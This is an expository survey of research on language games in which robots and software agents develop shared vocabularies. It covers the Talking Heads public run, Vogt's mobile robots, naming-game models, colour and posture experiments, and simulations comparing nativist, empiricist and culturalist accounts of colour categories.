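The second public run began in January 2000 as part of N01SE, an exhibition in Cambridge and London. It also used cameras in Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and Amsterdam, and later in the Palais de la Découverte, a Paris science museum where an estimated 300,000 people saw it.

In London, Underground trains passed beneath the gallery every few minutes, and the vibrations shifted the cameras on the floor. The agents' pointing depended on the cameras' calibration, so they increasingly misread each other's gestures. In the worst cases, the speaker and hearer looked at entirely different parts of the wall. Success fell sharply, and the vocabularies sometimes became chaotic. In early March, the team took the London and Cambridge cameras offline to deal with the alignment problems.

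Too many agents also arrived too soon. According to Steels and colleagues, the population in 1999 had grown gradually, so the agents had a solid vocabulary after a week, and thousands of newcomers could then adopt it. In 2000, a large population had to build a vocabulary from scratch at a few sites, and each agent played few games with any particular partner. A shared language still emerged eventually, and the run lasted until August.

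Some users learned to steer the vocabulary. A group of mostly University of Hull students sent their agents to Paris and taught them all the same words. One member reported that the group had at one point owned 16 of the 20 agents there, and that five of its words had entered the top ten. A mechanism that favours widely known words should behave this way, but it means that a list of popular words from 2000 may reflect an organised campaign more than anything the agents saw.

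Some users then taught their agents obscene words, which spread to installations that schoolchildren were visiting. The team paused the experiment, removed the swearwords and introduced restrictions. By Steels's account, members of the group responded by attacking the servers and bypassing the system that scheduled the agents. He concluded that researchers should not run such experiments in public, and that the learning mechanism could not withstand badly aligned cameras, a high turnover of agents or destructive users.

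These problems overlapped, so the public run could not show how much damage each did. Steels and colleagues studied some of them separately in simulations with 20 agents. In the first simulation, the agents had ten ready-made meanings and played 20,000 games. No vocabulary formed while their pointing was highly unreliable, but one formed when it was perfect, and success stayed high even after the errors returned to their original level. Errors in transmitting words had a similar effect. The agents therefore needed reliable signals mainly while they were building the vocabulary.

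The simulated agents also needed a fairly stable population. With no turnover, they reached complete success. Replacing one agent every 100 games lowered success somewhat, but the vocabulary survived. Replacing one every 10 games made it collapse, because newcomers had too little time to learn the existing words before more of the agents who knew them left.

The result about pointing is hard to reconcile with what happened in public. Steels and colleagues report that bad calibration destroyed established vocabularies, but the simulated vocabulary survived the same level of pointing error that had earlier prevented one from forming. One likely reason is that the simulated agents all knew the words before the errors returned, whereas newcomers kept arriving at the public sites and depended on pointing to learn. A misaligned camera can also do more harm than an inaccurate gesture, because if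 the two agents are looking at different shapes, even a word they both know well may not help the hearer find the topic.

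## How do two robots settle which object a word refers to?

Suppose two robots that have no words yet are looking at four lamps, and one says "huma". The hearer has no reason to attach the word to one lamp rather than another. The robots can't score the word either, because neither knows whether they had the same lamp in mind. They can't settle this by talking, since they are still building the language they would need. They therefore need a second channel, such as pointing, gaze or a visible action like Pierre's handing over the salt.

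Robots can use this channel before or after the speaker says a word. If the speaker points first, both robots are already attending to the same object when the hearer receives the word, and can treat it as the topic. This is called *joint attention*. If the hearer has to guess first, the channel can carry feedback about whether the guess was right.

In both cases the channel identifies only the object and leaves the word's meaning open. Wittgenstein raised this problem with his example of defining "two" by pointing at two nuts. A robot that knows which object is the topic still has to find a category for it, link the word to that category and reach agreement with its partner.

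The channel supplies more of the grounding when researchers want a name for each object than when they want words for properties. In the Talking Heads experiment, a hearer that knew the topic still had to work out whether a word meant "wide" or "large". Paul Vogt's experiments with mobile robots aimed for a name for each object, and a hearer that knows the topic already has most of what it needs to learn such a name.

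### Pointing without arms

*Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* (Steels and Vogt, 1997) describes language games between Lego vehicles about 30 cm long. The robots had touch, infrared and simple light sensors, but no cameras or arms. Their arena contained a charging station with a light on it, and boxes with lamps that drew on the same energy supply. The topic of a game could be the charging station, a box, an obstacle or one of the robots.

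The robots first had to find each other. Each emitted infrared light, and the speaker drove towards the hearer's light until the two could line up face to face. Each robot then turned a full circle while recording its sensor readings. It had no program for recognising objects, so it registered an object wherever the readings of a left and a right sensor crossed, which happens when the robot faces a light source directly.

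The speaker pointed by turning its whole body towards the topic. It had infrared emitters on all four sides, and the hearer counted the beams that swept past. Three beams, for example, meant that the topic was to the hearer's left. The count narrowed the topic's location only to a quarter of the surroundings. If the speaker didn't turn, it was talking about itself, a convention the programmers had fixed in advance.

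These preparations worked about 75% of the time. Sometimes a robot turned too far and lost track of its direction, or the hearer misread the speaker's turn. Such mistakes could also produce false successes, with the robots attending to different things, because the hearer checked the word against the object it believed the speaker had pointed at.

After about 45 games, the robots recognised the same context 88.5% of the time. They recognised each other as the topic in 31% of cases and did worse with other objects, though they were improving. Steels and Vogt report that the robots had developed a name for each robot, "(a b)" for the second and "(a c)" for the first. The lexicons they print support this only weakly, because the first robot had also used "(a b)" ten times for itself, with one success, and neither robot had yet used "(a c)" successfully. These simple machines could play a complete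 game, but the experiment was too short to show a stable vocabulary.

### Four lamps and a shortcut

Vogt continued this work in a doctoral thesis, which he defended in 2000 and later published as *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (Vogt, 2015). It describes a simpler arena, 2.5 metres square, with four lamps at different heights. Each of the two robots had four light sensors at the same heights as the lamps. When a robot turned, each lamp produced a peak in the readings, usually highest on the sensor at that lamp's height.

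For each peak, the program divided the highest reading on each sensor by the highest reading overall, so that a lamp gave more similar values from near and far. A lamp level with the lowest sensor might give the values (1.00, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00). The robots categorised these values by comparing them with stored prototypes.

When the robots had to find each other, a game took about a minute and a half, so Vogt placed them together by hand. He recorded 1,000 scenes, each from both robots' positions, and ran the games on a PC. He reused the recordings with different topics and roles, which let him play thousands of games and compare different rules on the same sensor data.

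Vogt could not get physical pointing to work well enough, so he replaced it with a program that compared the speaker's data for the topic with the hearer's data for each object in view, and picked the object whose peak was highest on the same sensor. He used the same comparison to check the hearer's guesses. The robots were in effect reading each other's internal data, which Vogt admits is implausible. His experiments therefore show what robots can learn once they share attention or receive feedback, but not how they could achieve either by themselves.

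The shortcut could not help a hearer that had not detected the topic. A lamp might be too far away or hidden behind the other robot, and two lamps in nearly the same direction could merge into one peak. In the main set of recordings, the hearer had the topic in view only about 80% of the time, which limited how often the robots could succeed.

Vogt estimates that random choices would succeed 29% of the time, since each robot detected three or four objects on average. This estimate leaves out games in which the hearer missed the topic. Including them lowers the chance rate to roughly 0.8 divided by 3.4, or 24%.

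### Four kinds of game

Vogt compared four games that differed in whether the hearer knew the topic in advance (joint attention) and whether the robots learned afterwards if the game had succeeded (feedback). The *ostensive game* had both. The *observational game* had only joint attention, and the *guessing game* had only feedback. The fourth game had neither, so the robots had to rely on cross-situational learning, comparing the scenes in which they heard a word.

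He also measured the *specificity* of the words, meaning how well a word identifies a single lamp:

specificity = 1 − *H*(lamp | word) / *H*(lamp)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four equally likely lamps, *H*(lamp) is 2 bits. A word that a robot uses for only one lamp leaves no uncertainty, so its specificity is 1. If the robot uses the word equally often for two lamps, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the specificity is 0.5. If it uses the word equally often for all four, the specificity is 0.

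The table gives averages over ten runs of 5,000 games, including the early games, when the robots had learned very little. Communicative success is Vogt's "actual success", not the robots' own count of successful games.

| Game | Hearer knows the topic beforehand | Robots receive feedback | Communicative success | Success by the robots' own count | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostensive | Yes | Yes | 67% | 67% | 0.65 |
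| Observational | Yes | No | 67% | 85% | 0.69 |
| Guessing | No | Yes | 35% | 35% | 0.82 |
| Cross-situational | No | No | 24% | 82% | 0.81 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the game needs a second channel. The robots counted 82% of their games as successes because the hearer usually found some meaning for the word that fitted something in view, but the two robots referred to the same lamp no more often than chance. Each robot used its words fairly consistently (specificity 0.81), but not for the same lamps as the other robot.

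The channel made little difference to the robots' ability to tell the lamps apart. Discriminative success was between 91% and 94% in all four games, and it exceeded 98% when the robots practised discrimination without any words. The robots could form useful categories alone, but they had to interact to agree on which lamp a word referred to.

The 67% in the first two rows is less impressive than it looks, because when the hearer already knows the topic, the game succeeds as long as the hearer links the word to that lamp, even if it also links the word to the other three. Vogt points out that the hearer had the topic in view about 79% of the time and that the robots counted about 83% of their observational games as successes. Multiplying the two gives 66%, very close to the measured 67%. A stricter test would remove joint attention after training and make the hearer find the lamp from the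 word alone.

### Why shared attention can produce vague words

If a robot links "huma" to two different lamps, it will sometimes choose the wrong one in a guessing game. Both robots then lower the score of the link they used, and the ambiguity tends to disappear. In an observational game, the hearer already knows which lamp the speaker means and uses the link that fits. The game succeeds with either lamp, so neither link stays weaker for long. Vogt reports that in the observational game, one robot used a frequent word almost equally often for all four lamps.

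This vagueness can be reduced even with joint attention. In these games, a speaker without a word for its category invented one only 2% of the time, so existing words had to cover many categories. When Vogt raised this probability to 40%, specificity in the observational game rose from 0.69 to 0.93, while communicative success stayed at about 66%. Lateral inhibition also affected specificity, which fell to 0.62 without it.

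The low rate of invention and scores that changed too slowly also held back the guessing game. Vogt therefore reran both games with more frequent invention, faster score changes and new gears for the robots. In the guessing game, the hearer could now store a new meaning for a word after misunderstanding it. Over ten runs of 10,000 games, communicative success averaged 70% in the observational game and about 63% in the guessing game. With the same rate of invention, specificity was about 0.94 in both. Most of the original gap had therefore come from the settings, and the remaining advantage of joint attention was largely faster learning.

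Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, describes the improved guessing game in more detail. For this set of recordings, chance was 23.5% and the ceiling was 79.5%. Success was slightly below 80% at the end, although the book puts it at about 75%. The robots successfully used 16 words for the four lamps, and about seven of those words were common. A lamp often had more than one name, but a common word rarely referred to more than one lamp.

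Vogt also tested how much information a correction has to contain. In one version, he showed the hearer the right lamp after a wrong guess, as the Talking Heads did, but with his shortcut instead of pointing. In the other, he told the hearer only that it was wrong, and it then attached the word to an object chosen at random. Both methods raised success from 35% to around 40%, with no significant difference between them. Random choices work here because there are so few lamps, and Vogt warns that they may not work in a more complex environment.

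Feedback has to be reliable, though. In one experiment, Vogt reduced the differences in height between the lamps, so a lamp often registered strongly on more than one sensor. The robots could still distinguish the lamps as well as before, but their communicative success fell to around chance. The program's comparison of peaks had become unreliable, so the robots received wrong feedback. Vogt also used this comparison to measure their success, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

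### Learning from many scenes

Cross-situational learning failed on the Lego robots, but their arena was poorly suited to it. The method works only if the right object is present more consistently than the others when the learner hears a word. If each scene shows four objects out of a hundred, the learner can soon rule out the wrong ones. Vogt's hearers usually had most of the four lamps in view and missed the right one about a fifth of the time, so a wrong lamp was present about as often as the right one.

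The learning rule was also crude. A hearer attached a new word to one randomly chosen object instead of keeping a count for every object in view. Both robots then strengthened whatever links they had used, right or wrong. The result is evidence against this version of cross-situational learning in this arena, but we can conclude little from it about the method in general.

In 2003, Vogt and Hans Coumans compared the observational, guessing and cross-situational games again, using simulated agents that could this time learn without joint attention or feedback. Vogt (2006), in *Language evolution and robotics*, reports that cross-situational learning was much slower than the other two methods, and that a population had difficulty agreeing on its words. The simulations also supported the earlier finding that the guessing game puts more pressure on agents to remove ambiguity.

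Later work suggested ways to help the learner, such as having it assume that different words name different things, a bias that some researchers also attribute to children. In 2006, Vogt and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that cross-situational learning can work even when each scene offers many possible meanings, but only under assumptions that he calls unrealistic. The method becomes much weaker with real robots, with many agents, or when some words are far more common than others. In the preface to his book, Vogt writes that he has come to see cross-situational learning as the basic way people learn words, but that learning a human-sized vocabulary also takes cues such as joint attention or correction.

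### Do the designers give away part of the answer?

Robots with better bodies still needed shortcuts. Sony's QRIO humanoids had arms, but they could not see one another's pointing gestures well enough, so the speaker's program sent the direction directly to the hearer. In the 2016 experiment by Spranger and colleagues, pointing was of little use for the moving block because the movement was already over. The robots instead used two gestures whose meanings the researchers had set beforehand.

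One objection is that such provisions give the agents part of what the experiments are supposed to explain. A prearranged gesture is already a small shared language. A theory meant to explain how a word comes to refer to a particular thing also seems to beg the question if the program tells the hearer which thing the speaker means.

This objection is stronger against some shortcuts than others. A QRIO robot that receives a direction still has to find an object there in its own world model and work out which of the object's features the word describes. Vogt's program gave the hearer more help, because it selected the matching object in the hearer's data, and the words in his arena only named the lamps. The prearranged gestures revealed little about the phrase "across the red region", since they only let the hearer report which scene it had chosen. But an experiment that uses such gestures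 can't explain how a population comes to share its first signals.

Defenders of the method can reply that children don't start from nothing either. Parents and children often attend to the same thing before the parent names it. Vogt cites studies from the 1980s by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who found that children who spent more time in joint attention later had larger vocabularies. If children are already capable of joint attention when they learn words, researchers may build it into a model of word learning and leave its origins for another theory to explain.

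That reply justifies giving robots some form of joint attention, but not a perfect one. A child has to follow an adult's gaze or gesture and sometimes gets it wrong, whereas Vogt's program matched the robots' data for them. The studies of vocabulary size show only a correlation, so they don't establish that joint attention caused the difference. Children can also sometimes do without joint attention. In experiments by Tomasello and Michelle Barton in 1994, children learned new words equally well in conditions resembling the observational game and the guessing game. Researchers also dispute how much correction children receive.

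Vogt responded by starting to measure the cues children get. His team recorded children in the Netherlands and Mozambique during their second year and noted how often the people around them pointed, gave feedback or attended to an object with them. The team planned to run language games with the same mix of cues and check whether the agents' vocabularies grew like the children's. In 2013, Vogt estimated that finishing the model might take another 15 years.

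## What does a physical robot show that a simulation cannot?

The shortcuts in Vogt's and Steels's experiments each replaced a step that the robots could not manage. A simulation can replace every step between the world and the word, and the agents will still agree on names. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied a very simple game of this kind, often called the *minimal naming game*. It has *N* agents and one object, and at the start no agent has a name for the object. In each round, the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and they follow these rules:

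- The speaker says one of the names it knows, or invents one if it knows none.
- If the hearer does not know the name, the game fails and the hearer adds the name to its list.
- If the hearer knows the name, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other names.

The agents do not score names or compare how well they have worked so far. Analyzing one object is enough because two agents almost never invent the same name, so the population settles on a name for each object separately.

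The population is certain to agree eventually. From any starting point, one agent might speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time. In the first game, the hearer learns the name if it doesn't already have it, and in the second, both agents delete all other names. After 2(*N* − 1) games, every agent has only that name. This sequence is very unlikely, but it always has a nonzero probability, so the probability that the population never agrees is zero.

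In practice, agents agree much sooner than this argument suggests. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of games needed grows roughly as *N*^(3/2). They explain this by considering the moment when the agents' lists are longest and about *N*/2 different names are in circulation. If each agent knows *k* of them, the hearer knows the speaker's name with a probability of about 2*k*/*N*. A failure adds one name to the hearer's list, while a success deletes about 2*k* names from the two lists together. Additions and deletions balance when 1 ≈ (2*k*/*N*) × 2*k*, which gives *k* ≈ √*N*/2. The whole population then holds a number of names proportional to *N*^(3/2), and collecting them takes about that many games. A population 100 times larger therefore needs about 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent.

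The agents in Baronchelli and colleagues' model perceive nothing, so the program would run the same way whether the objects were people, websites or music files, all of which the paper mentions as possibilities. Agreement on a name is therefore not evidence of grounding by itself. The model also assumes that both agents can tell from what happens next whether the game succeeded, for instance because the hearer hands over the right object. Vogt's Lego robots needed help to tell whether a game had succeeded.

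### Problems that appear only with a body

The minimal game takes each object's identity as given, but a physical robot has to work out whether it is seeing the same object again. When Steels and his colleagues had QRIO humanoids name 15 physical objects, communicative success rose above 90%, but the agents represented more than 15 objects. An object standing up in one scene and lying down in the next looked so different that they stored it as two individuals, each with its own name.

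The solution was to let the robots watch an object while an experimenter moved it. The vision system predicted where the object would appear in the next image, so it could follow the object even as its appearance changed. When a robot saw one individual turn into another, it merged the two records and kept both names. This reduced the number of individuals to 15. The mistake had not shown up in the success rate, since two robots can communicate well with separate names for a standing and a lying object. It also can't occur in a simulation where the agents are given each object's identity.

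In *Grounding Symbols in Perception with two Interacting Autonomous Robots*, Baillie describes other problems that arose when he set out to repeat the Talking Heads experiment with two AIBO robot dogs in an ordinary laboratory. The original cameras had fixed positions and received a start signal over the network, but an AIBO first had to find its partner. Baillie therefore made the hearer move its head slightly while the speaker compared successive images to detect the movement. The speaker then beeped to get the hearer's attention.

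The robots also needed a way to look at the same place and to point. AIBO's leg is too imprecise for pointing, and a robot with one camera cannot easily follow a line through space. Baillie put a blinking laser pointer on each robot's head, so that the other robot could find the red dot in its own image. This is closer to real pointing than the directions that QRIO robots transmitted to each other, although it is still unlike the way animals point.

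Dividing the image into objects is also harder in an ordinary room. Each coloured shape on the whiteboard produced one segment, but in a cluttered room a segment might be half a chair or a patch of shadow, and the two robots might divide the same view differently. Baillie therefore wrote of "regions" instead of objects. His article presents only a plan and some early tests, so it shows what the Talking Heads setup had simplified but does not establish whether the agents could build a vocabulary without those simplifications.

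### The yellow duck

A simulation and a robot experiment usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what the robot contributed. Bleys (2015), in *Language strategies for the domain of colour*, separated two of these differences. He used scenes that Michael Spranger and Martin Loetzsch had recorded with two QRIO robots in an office. Each scene contained two to four objects from a set of 20, including buckets, foam bricks and toy animals.

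The robots averaged the colour of each object's pixels and converted it into three numbers. L\* measures lightness, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. Equal distances in this colour space are meant to correspond to equal differences in what people see. In one scene, the robots looked at a yellow duck and two bluish objects from different sides:

| Object | First robot (L\*, a\*, b\*) | Second robot (L\*, a\*, b\*) | Distance between the measurements |
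|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow duck | 50.5, 26.7, 39.6 | 62.2, 27.9, 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Blue object | 35.5, 7.7, −40.7 | 35.6, 7.2, −39.0 | 1.8 |
| Greenish-blue object | 51.2, −17.1, −14.0 | 52.8, −20.1, −11.3 | 4.3 |

The duck looked much lighter and yellower to the second robot than to the first, but about equally red to both. Across all the scenes, the two robots' measurements of an object differed by an average distance of 6.7. A programmer could add random noise of that size to a simulation, but would first have to measure robots to know the right size. Adding the same noise to every object would also fail to reproduce the contrast between the duck and the blue object.

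Bleys then compared three kinds of perception. In the *simulated* condition, both agents received the same colours, drawn at random from the Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. In the *shared* condition, both agents received measurements from one robot. In the *individual* condition, each agent received measurements from a different robot. He matched the simulated scenes to the recorded ones in the number of objects and in the smallest and largest differences between colours. Comparing the simulated and shared conditions therefore shows the effect of using the colours of real objects, and comparing the shared and individual conditions shows the effect of having two points of view.

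He ran four experiments in each condition:

| Experiment | What the agents started with | What they could change | Communicative success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | English colour categories | Nothing | Roughly 80% |
| Acquisition | A tutor with English categories and a learner with none | The learner's words and categories | Almost as high as the baseline after 2,000 games |
| Formation | Ten agents with no words or categories | Everything | Higher than baseline and acquisition |
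| Adaptation | Ten agents with English categories | The position of each category, but not the number | Higher than the baseline in all three conditions |

Bleys gives only the 80% success rate as a number and shows the others in a bar chart. In the baseline, real objects made the game easier and separate points of view made it slightly harder. Games failed when the English categories could not distinguish the topic from the other objects.

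The agents in the formation experiment did better mainly because they could create as many categories as they needed, about 20 in the two robot conditions and about 25 in the simulated one. Steels points out that when a single colour word is not enough, an English speaker would say something like "bluish green", so the result does not mean that the agents had invented a better language than English. The adaptation experiment is a fairer comparison because the number of categories stayed the same. Its agents still beat the baseline, so letting categories shift with use worked better than keeping them fixed and identical.

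In Bleys's comparison, the agents' categories for the same word ended up closer together with colours recorded by robots than in the simulation, even when two robots supplied the measurements. Bleys concludes that embodiment had a positive effect overall, but his comparison suggests that the benefit came from the objects and not from the robots' bodies. Nearly half of the recorded colours were red or green, and none were pink, grey or white, so the agents had few clusters of colour to choose from. A simulation that drew its colours from the same 20 objects would presumably have the same advantage.

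The choice of objects also made the agents' categories more like English ones. In another formation experiment, Bleys limited the agents to eight categories and had them name 86 colour chips that English speakers name consistently. Agents with simulated perception agreed with the English speakers on about 31 chips, compared with 49 for agents with shared robot perception and 46 for those with individual robot perception. According to Bleys, the toys and boxes were better examples of the English categories than the random chips. This matters when researchers use such experiments to test whether colour categories are innate or learned.

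The difference in point of view did require two robots, but it hindered the agents only slightly. However, the light in the office was constant, and an earlier analysis of the same recordings found that colour varied less between the robots than any other feature, while the positions of objects varied much more. The experiment therefore shows that agents can tolerate a realistic amount of disagreement about colour under good conditions, but it would be risky to assume the same for spatial words such as "left" or "near".

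### Words for what a body can do

Two cameras could have played the colour game just as well as two humanoid robots. The action game, in which the robots name postures, makes more use of the body. Each QRIO robot had to connect a word with both the sight of a posture and the movement that produces it, although it could never see its own body the way it saw its partner's.

The robot learned this connection in front of the mirror. According to Steels, it separated the upper body from the background and reduced its outline to seven numbers that don't change with the body's position or size in the image. It then found the stored example with the most similar numbers and strengthened the link between that example and the movement it was performing.

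The ten agents reached 100% success in about 2,000 games, but those games covered only the naming stage, which began after every agent had finished with the mirror. By then the task was close to an ordinary naming game, and the agents needed only slightly more than the 1,500 games that Loetzsch's simulated agents had needed for ten objects. The success curve is therefore weak evidence of how well the robots grounded the postures, and the better evidence is that they could recognise and perform them at all.

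Steels and Spranger also found that the robots could learn without the mirror. Suppose a robot has learned from watching others what "raise both arms" looks like, but doesn't know which of its own movements produces that posture. When a speaker asks for the posture and the robot makes the wrong movement, the speaker demonstrates the right posture. After repeated corrections, the robot can find the movement that matches the word. It can also learn the movement first and the appearance later. In this version, language helps to build the link between seeing and doing, which is more interesting for theories of grounding than if language only labelled links that already existed.

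Both versions assume that the robots have the same body shape. In 2010 Steels and his team moved the game to Myon, a humanoid that Manfred Hild's group had built at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Steels reports that this was relatively easy once they had adapted the lowest-level routines for sensing and movement. The transfer shows that the method works on more than one model of robot, but it does not test the assumption about body shape, because the Myon robots also had identical bodies. A harder test would pair robots whose bodies differ, as a child's and an adult's do when the child copies the adult. It could pair a Myon with a QRIO, or a tall robot with a short one.

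Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this work. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, write that Steels's language games and two other lines of research "only considered the emergence of object labeling or naming", but the action game is a clear counterexample. Steels and Loreto (2010), in *Modeling the Formation of Language in Embodied Agents*, also list a construction game, in which one robot builds an object from another's instructions, and a game about describing events. They report an experiment in which agents developed grammatical markers for who does what to whom.

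Tinker and colleagues have a stronger case when they add that researchers have explored verbs much less than names for objects. A robot holds a posture, and the word for it doesn't have to combine with any other word. Tinker and colleagues' own robot, which resembles a small truck crane, has to carry out commands such as "push left" on an object of a given colour and shape. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 of them and then succeeded in 85% of its attempts at the other 120. But the robot exists only in a physics simulator. A tutor also supplied all the words, so this was an acquisition experiment with a single learner, whereas the QRIO agents invented their vocabulary.

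### Recording once, playing many times

One practical reason to use a simulator is that physical trials take much longer. Tinker's robot needed about 60,000 trials. If each took a minute, roughly as long as a game between the Talking Heads cameras, a physical robot would need six weeks of nonstop operation to complete one run. Bleys's formation experiment involved 10,000 games for each of ten agents, or 50,000 games per run. At the same rate, ten runs in each of the two robot conditions, a million games in total, would take nearly two years. The largest population in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* had 1,000 agents and played 50 million games with stored images, which would take a pair of cameras about 95 years.

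Many researchers therefore compromise by recording scenes on robots once and replaying them to software agents. Vogt did this with his Lego robots and Bleys with colour, and researchers have also done it with spatial language. The agents get real measurements, including the awkward ones, and can play any number of games. Recordings also make comparisons fairer, since researchers can test every learning rule on the same scenes. Bleys could not have isolated the effect of a second point of view as cleanly if the robots had seen new scenes in each condition.

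A physical robot that has trouble telling two blocks apart can walk around them or wait for a person to step out of the way. An agent that plays with recordings can't move, so it has to accept whatever view the robot had at the time. If an object looked dull from one side when the scene was recorded, it will look equally dull in every later game that uses the scene.

Replaying recorded scenes also removes the errors of a live game. The software passes the word to the hearer and tells both agents which object the other has chosen, so neither can misread a gesture or look away at the wrong moment. In London, passing trains gradually moved the Talking Heads cameras until the agents could no longer interpret each other's pointing. Scenes recorded on the first morning would not have included this drift, and the vocabulary would probably have looked stable. Success with recorded scenes is better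 evidence about categories and words than about whether robots could keep a conversation going.

The agents' choices also have no effect on a recorded scene. A wrong choice changes some scores, but the next scene stays the same. When Pierre hands Mary the salt at a real table, the salt moves, and the table has changed by the time she makes her next request. If he spills it, they have a new problem to talk about. This difference matters little for a word like "red", but much more for "push" or "give", whose meaning lies partly in what the action changes.

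A physics simulator shows the consequences of a robot's actions but lacks the irregularities of real perception. Tinker's robot can push an object and see it move, but its camera captures only 16 by 16 pixels of a tidy artificial world that contains two objects at a time. A live robot has to deal with both irregular perception and the consequences of acting in the same game, whereas recordings preserve only the irregularities.

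### What if the agents' senses differ?

The two QRIO robots disagreed about the duck even though they had the same type of camera. In a larger or older group of robots, some cameras would be badly calibrated and others broken. *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in populations of software agents whose sensors can differ or fail, and reports that its method copes with both.

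In their method, the speaker looks for a word that fits the topic much better than it fits anything else in view. It scores each word by how similar the word's meaning is to the topic, minus how similar that meaning is to the closest other object. It then chooses the word with the highest score. This resembles the saliency calculation in the Talking Heads experiment, but it compares whole word meanings instead of single sensory channels.

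Agents can understand each other even when their sensors give different measurements. Suppose one agent measures the redness of a tomato as 0.8 and that of a lemon as 0.3, while another agent's faulty camera gives 0.5 and 0.2. Each agent learns the meaning of "red" from its own measurements, so the first stores a value near 0.8 and the second a value near 0.5. Both will pick the tomato when they hear "red". The difference would cause errors only if the agents exchanged the numbers themselves, which the rules of the game forbid.

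If a sensor fails after the agents have built their vocabulary, the affected agent's stored meanings no longer match what it measures, and it has to rely on its other sensory channels while it adjusts. An agent that has lost colour altogether can follow the word "red" only when red objects also differ from the others in some way it can still detect, such as size, because no learning rule can recover a distinction that none of the agent's sensors pick up.

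According to *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), most models of emergent communication still assume that all agents represent their surroundings in the same way. Its experiments with neural networks show that agents with different senses can adapt and communicate successfully, but that the mismatch affects how efficient and consistent their signals are. A high success rate can therefore hide problems with the signals, much as it hid the surplus individuals in the QRIO naming game.

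*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Mahaut and colleagues, in which different pre-trained vision networks learned a shared set of signals by playing a referential game. In that game, the agents learn from whether the receiver picks the right object. The 2026 study removes this shared feedback, so each agent has only its own perceptions and the messages it receives. This is more demanding than most robot games, where pointing or a nod can correct a misunderstanding even if the robots see the object differently.

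In all these studies, the agents are software, and the designers decide how the agents' senses differ. The designers can darken one camera or switch off a channel and measure exactly how much worse the agents do. Physical robots offer less control, but they produce differences that no one thought to include, such as a duck that looks much yellower from one side while the blue object next to it hardly changes.

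## Can games decide between rival theories of where concepts come from?

Comparing the nativist, empiricist and culturalist accounts requires agents that all perceive the same thing and differ only in where their categories come from. The studies of mismatched sensors instead keep the learning method fixed and change what the agents perceive. Steels and Belpaeme compared the three accounts in simulation, using colour.

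### One colour space, three sources of categories

All the agents perceived colours in the L\*a\*b\* space that Bleys later used with the QRIO recordings. Their world consisted of 1,269 Munsell chips, and in each game they saw four, one of which was the topic. In the first experiment, the four chips were at least 50 units apart, almost three times the distance between the two QRIO robots' measurements of the yellow duck.

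Each category is a small neural network. Each unit in the network responds most strongly to one colour, and its response falls as colours get further from that one. For a colour at distance *d*, the response is exp(−*d*²/200), which is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.61 at 10 and 0.14 at 20. The network adds up its units' responses, giving some more weight than others, and the agent puts each colour in the category whose network gives the highest total.

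The empiricist agents learn alone, without words, and start with no categories. When an agent succeeds in singling out a topic, it strengthens the units that responded to the topic. When it fails, it creates a new category centred on the topic, unless it already succeeds at least 95% of the time, in which case it adds a unit to the category that fits best. Unused units slowly weaken.

The nativist agents cannot learn categories. Their genes specify the networks directly. After each generation, the program keeps the half of the population that discriminated best and adds one mutated copy of each survivor. A mutation adds or removes a category, or a unit within one.

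The culturalist agents learn like the empiricist ones, but they also play guessing games. If a word succeeds, the speaker and hearer strengthen both the word and its category. If the speaker points to a chip for which the hearer has no distinguishing category, the hearer creates one.

All three methods produced categories good enough to tell the chips apart. Ten individual learners reached almost 100% discriminative success within 1,000 games, compared with about 26% for categories created at random. Ten culturalist agents also reached about 90% communicative success. They could not easily do better, because agents give different names to some colours on the border between two categories, as people do.

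The methods differed in how similar the agents became. Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 means that the sets are identical. They ran five separate populations with each method. Averaging their results gives the following:

| Source of categories | Distance between agents in the same population | Distance between agents in different populations |
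|---|---|---|
| Individual learning | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Genetic evolution | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Learning with language games | 0.4 | 5.1 |

Agents that learned individually formed categories that differed almost as much within a population as between populations. Evolution and language each gave the members of a population nearly identical categories, but different populations formed different categories.

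Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Populations that played language games were only half as far from each other as populations of individual learners were. But these populations never communicated with each other, so language cannot have coordinated them, and something else must have lowered the distance. One candidate is the number of categories, since the measure gives lower values when agents have more of them.

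On this evidence, the nativist and culturalist agents tied. In another experiment, 20 agents inherited their categories and learned only their words, and the best communicators survived. These agents also ended up with shared categories and communicated successfully. Steels and Belpaeme prefer cultural learning mainly because it is faster. When they added four new colours to a set of seven, learners adapted after about two dozen games, while evolving agents took about 20 generations. However, the learners in that test worked alone, so it shows how fast learning is in general, not how fast agents learn through language.

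### Can the world supply the categories?

An empiricist would expect people to share colour categories because some colours are much more common than others, so chips drawn evenly from the whole range of colours give an empiricist agent little to discover. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the individual learning experiment with two sets of 25,000 pixels from photographs, one of animals, plants and landscapes and the other of streets, shops and buildings. The agents played until they had an average of 11 categories, the number of basic colour terms in English.

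With colours taken from photographs, the agents' categories were more similar than with evenly distributed colours, but still clearly different. The learning rule may have caused these differences, because it centres each new category on whatever colour the agent has just failed to distinguish. To check, Steels and Belpaeme replaced it with a standard clustering algorithm, which groups similar colours directly. With clustering, the agents' categories differed about half as much for the photographs as for evenly distributed colours. Clustering the same data in a slightly different model of colour perception also produced noticeably different categories, so robots with different cameras may not find the same categories by themselves.

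The photographs did little to make the categories more like human ones. The correlation with human colour categories was 0.62 for natural scenes, 0.58 for urban scenes and 0.56 for random colours. Steels and Belpaeme still allow that people might learn their categories from the world, and that an agent with more experience and a more realistic body might do so too.

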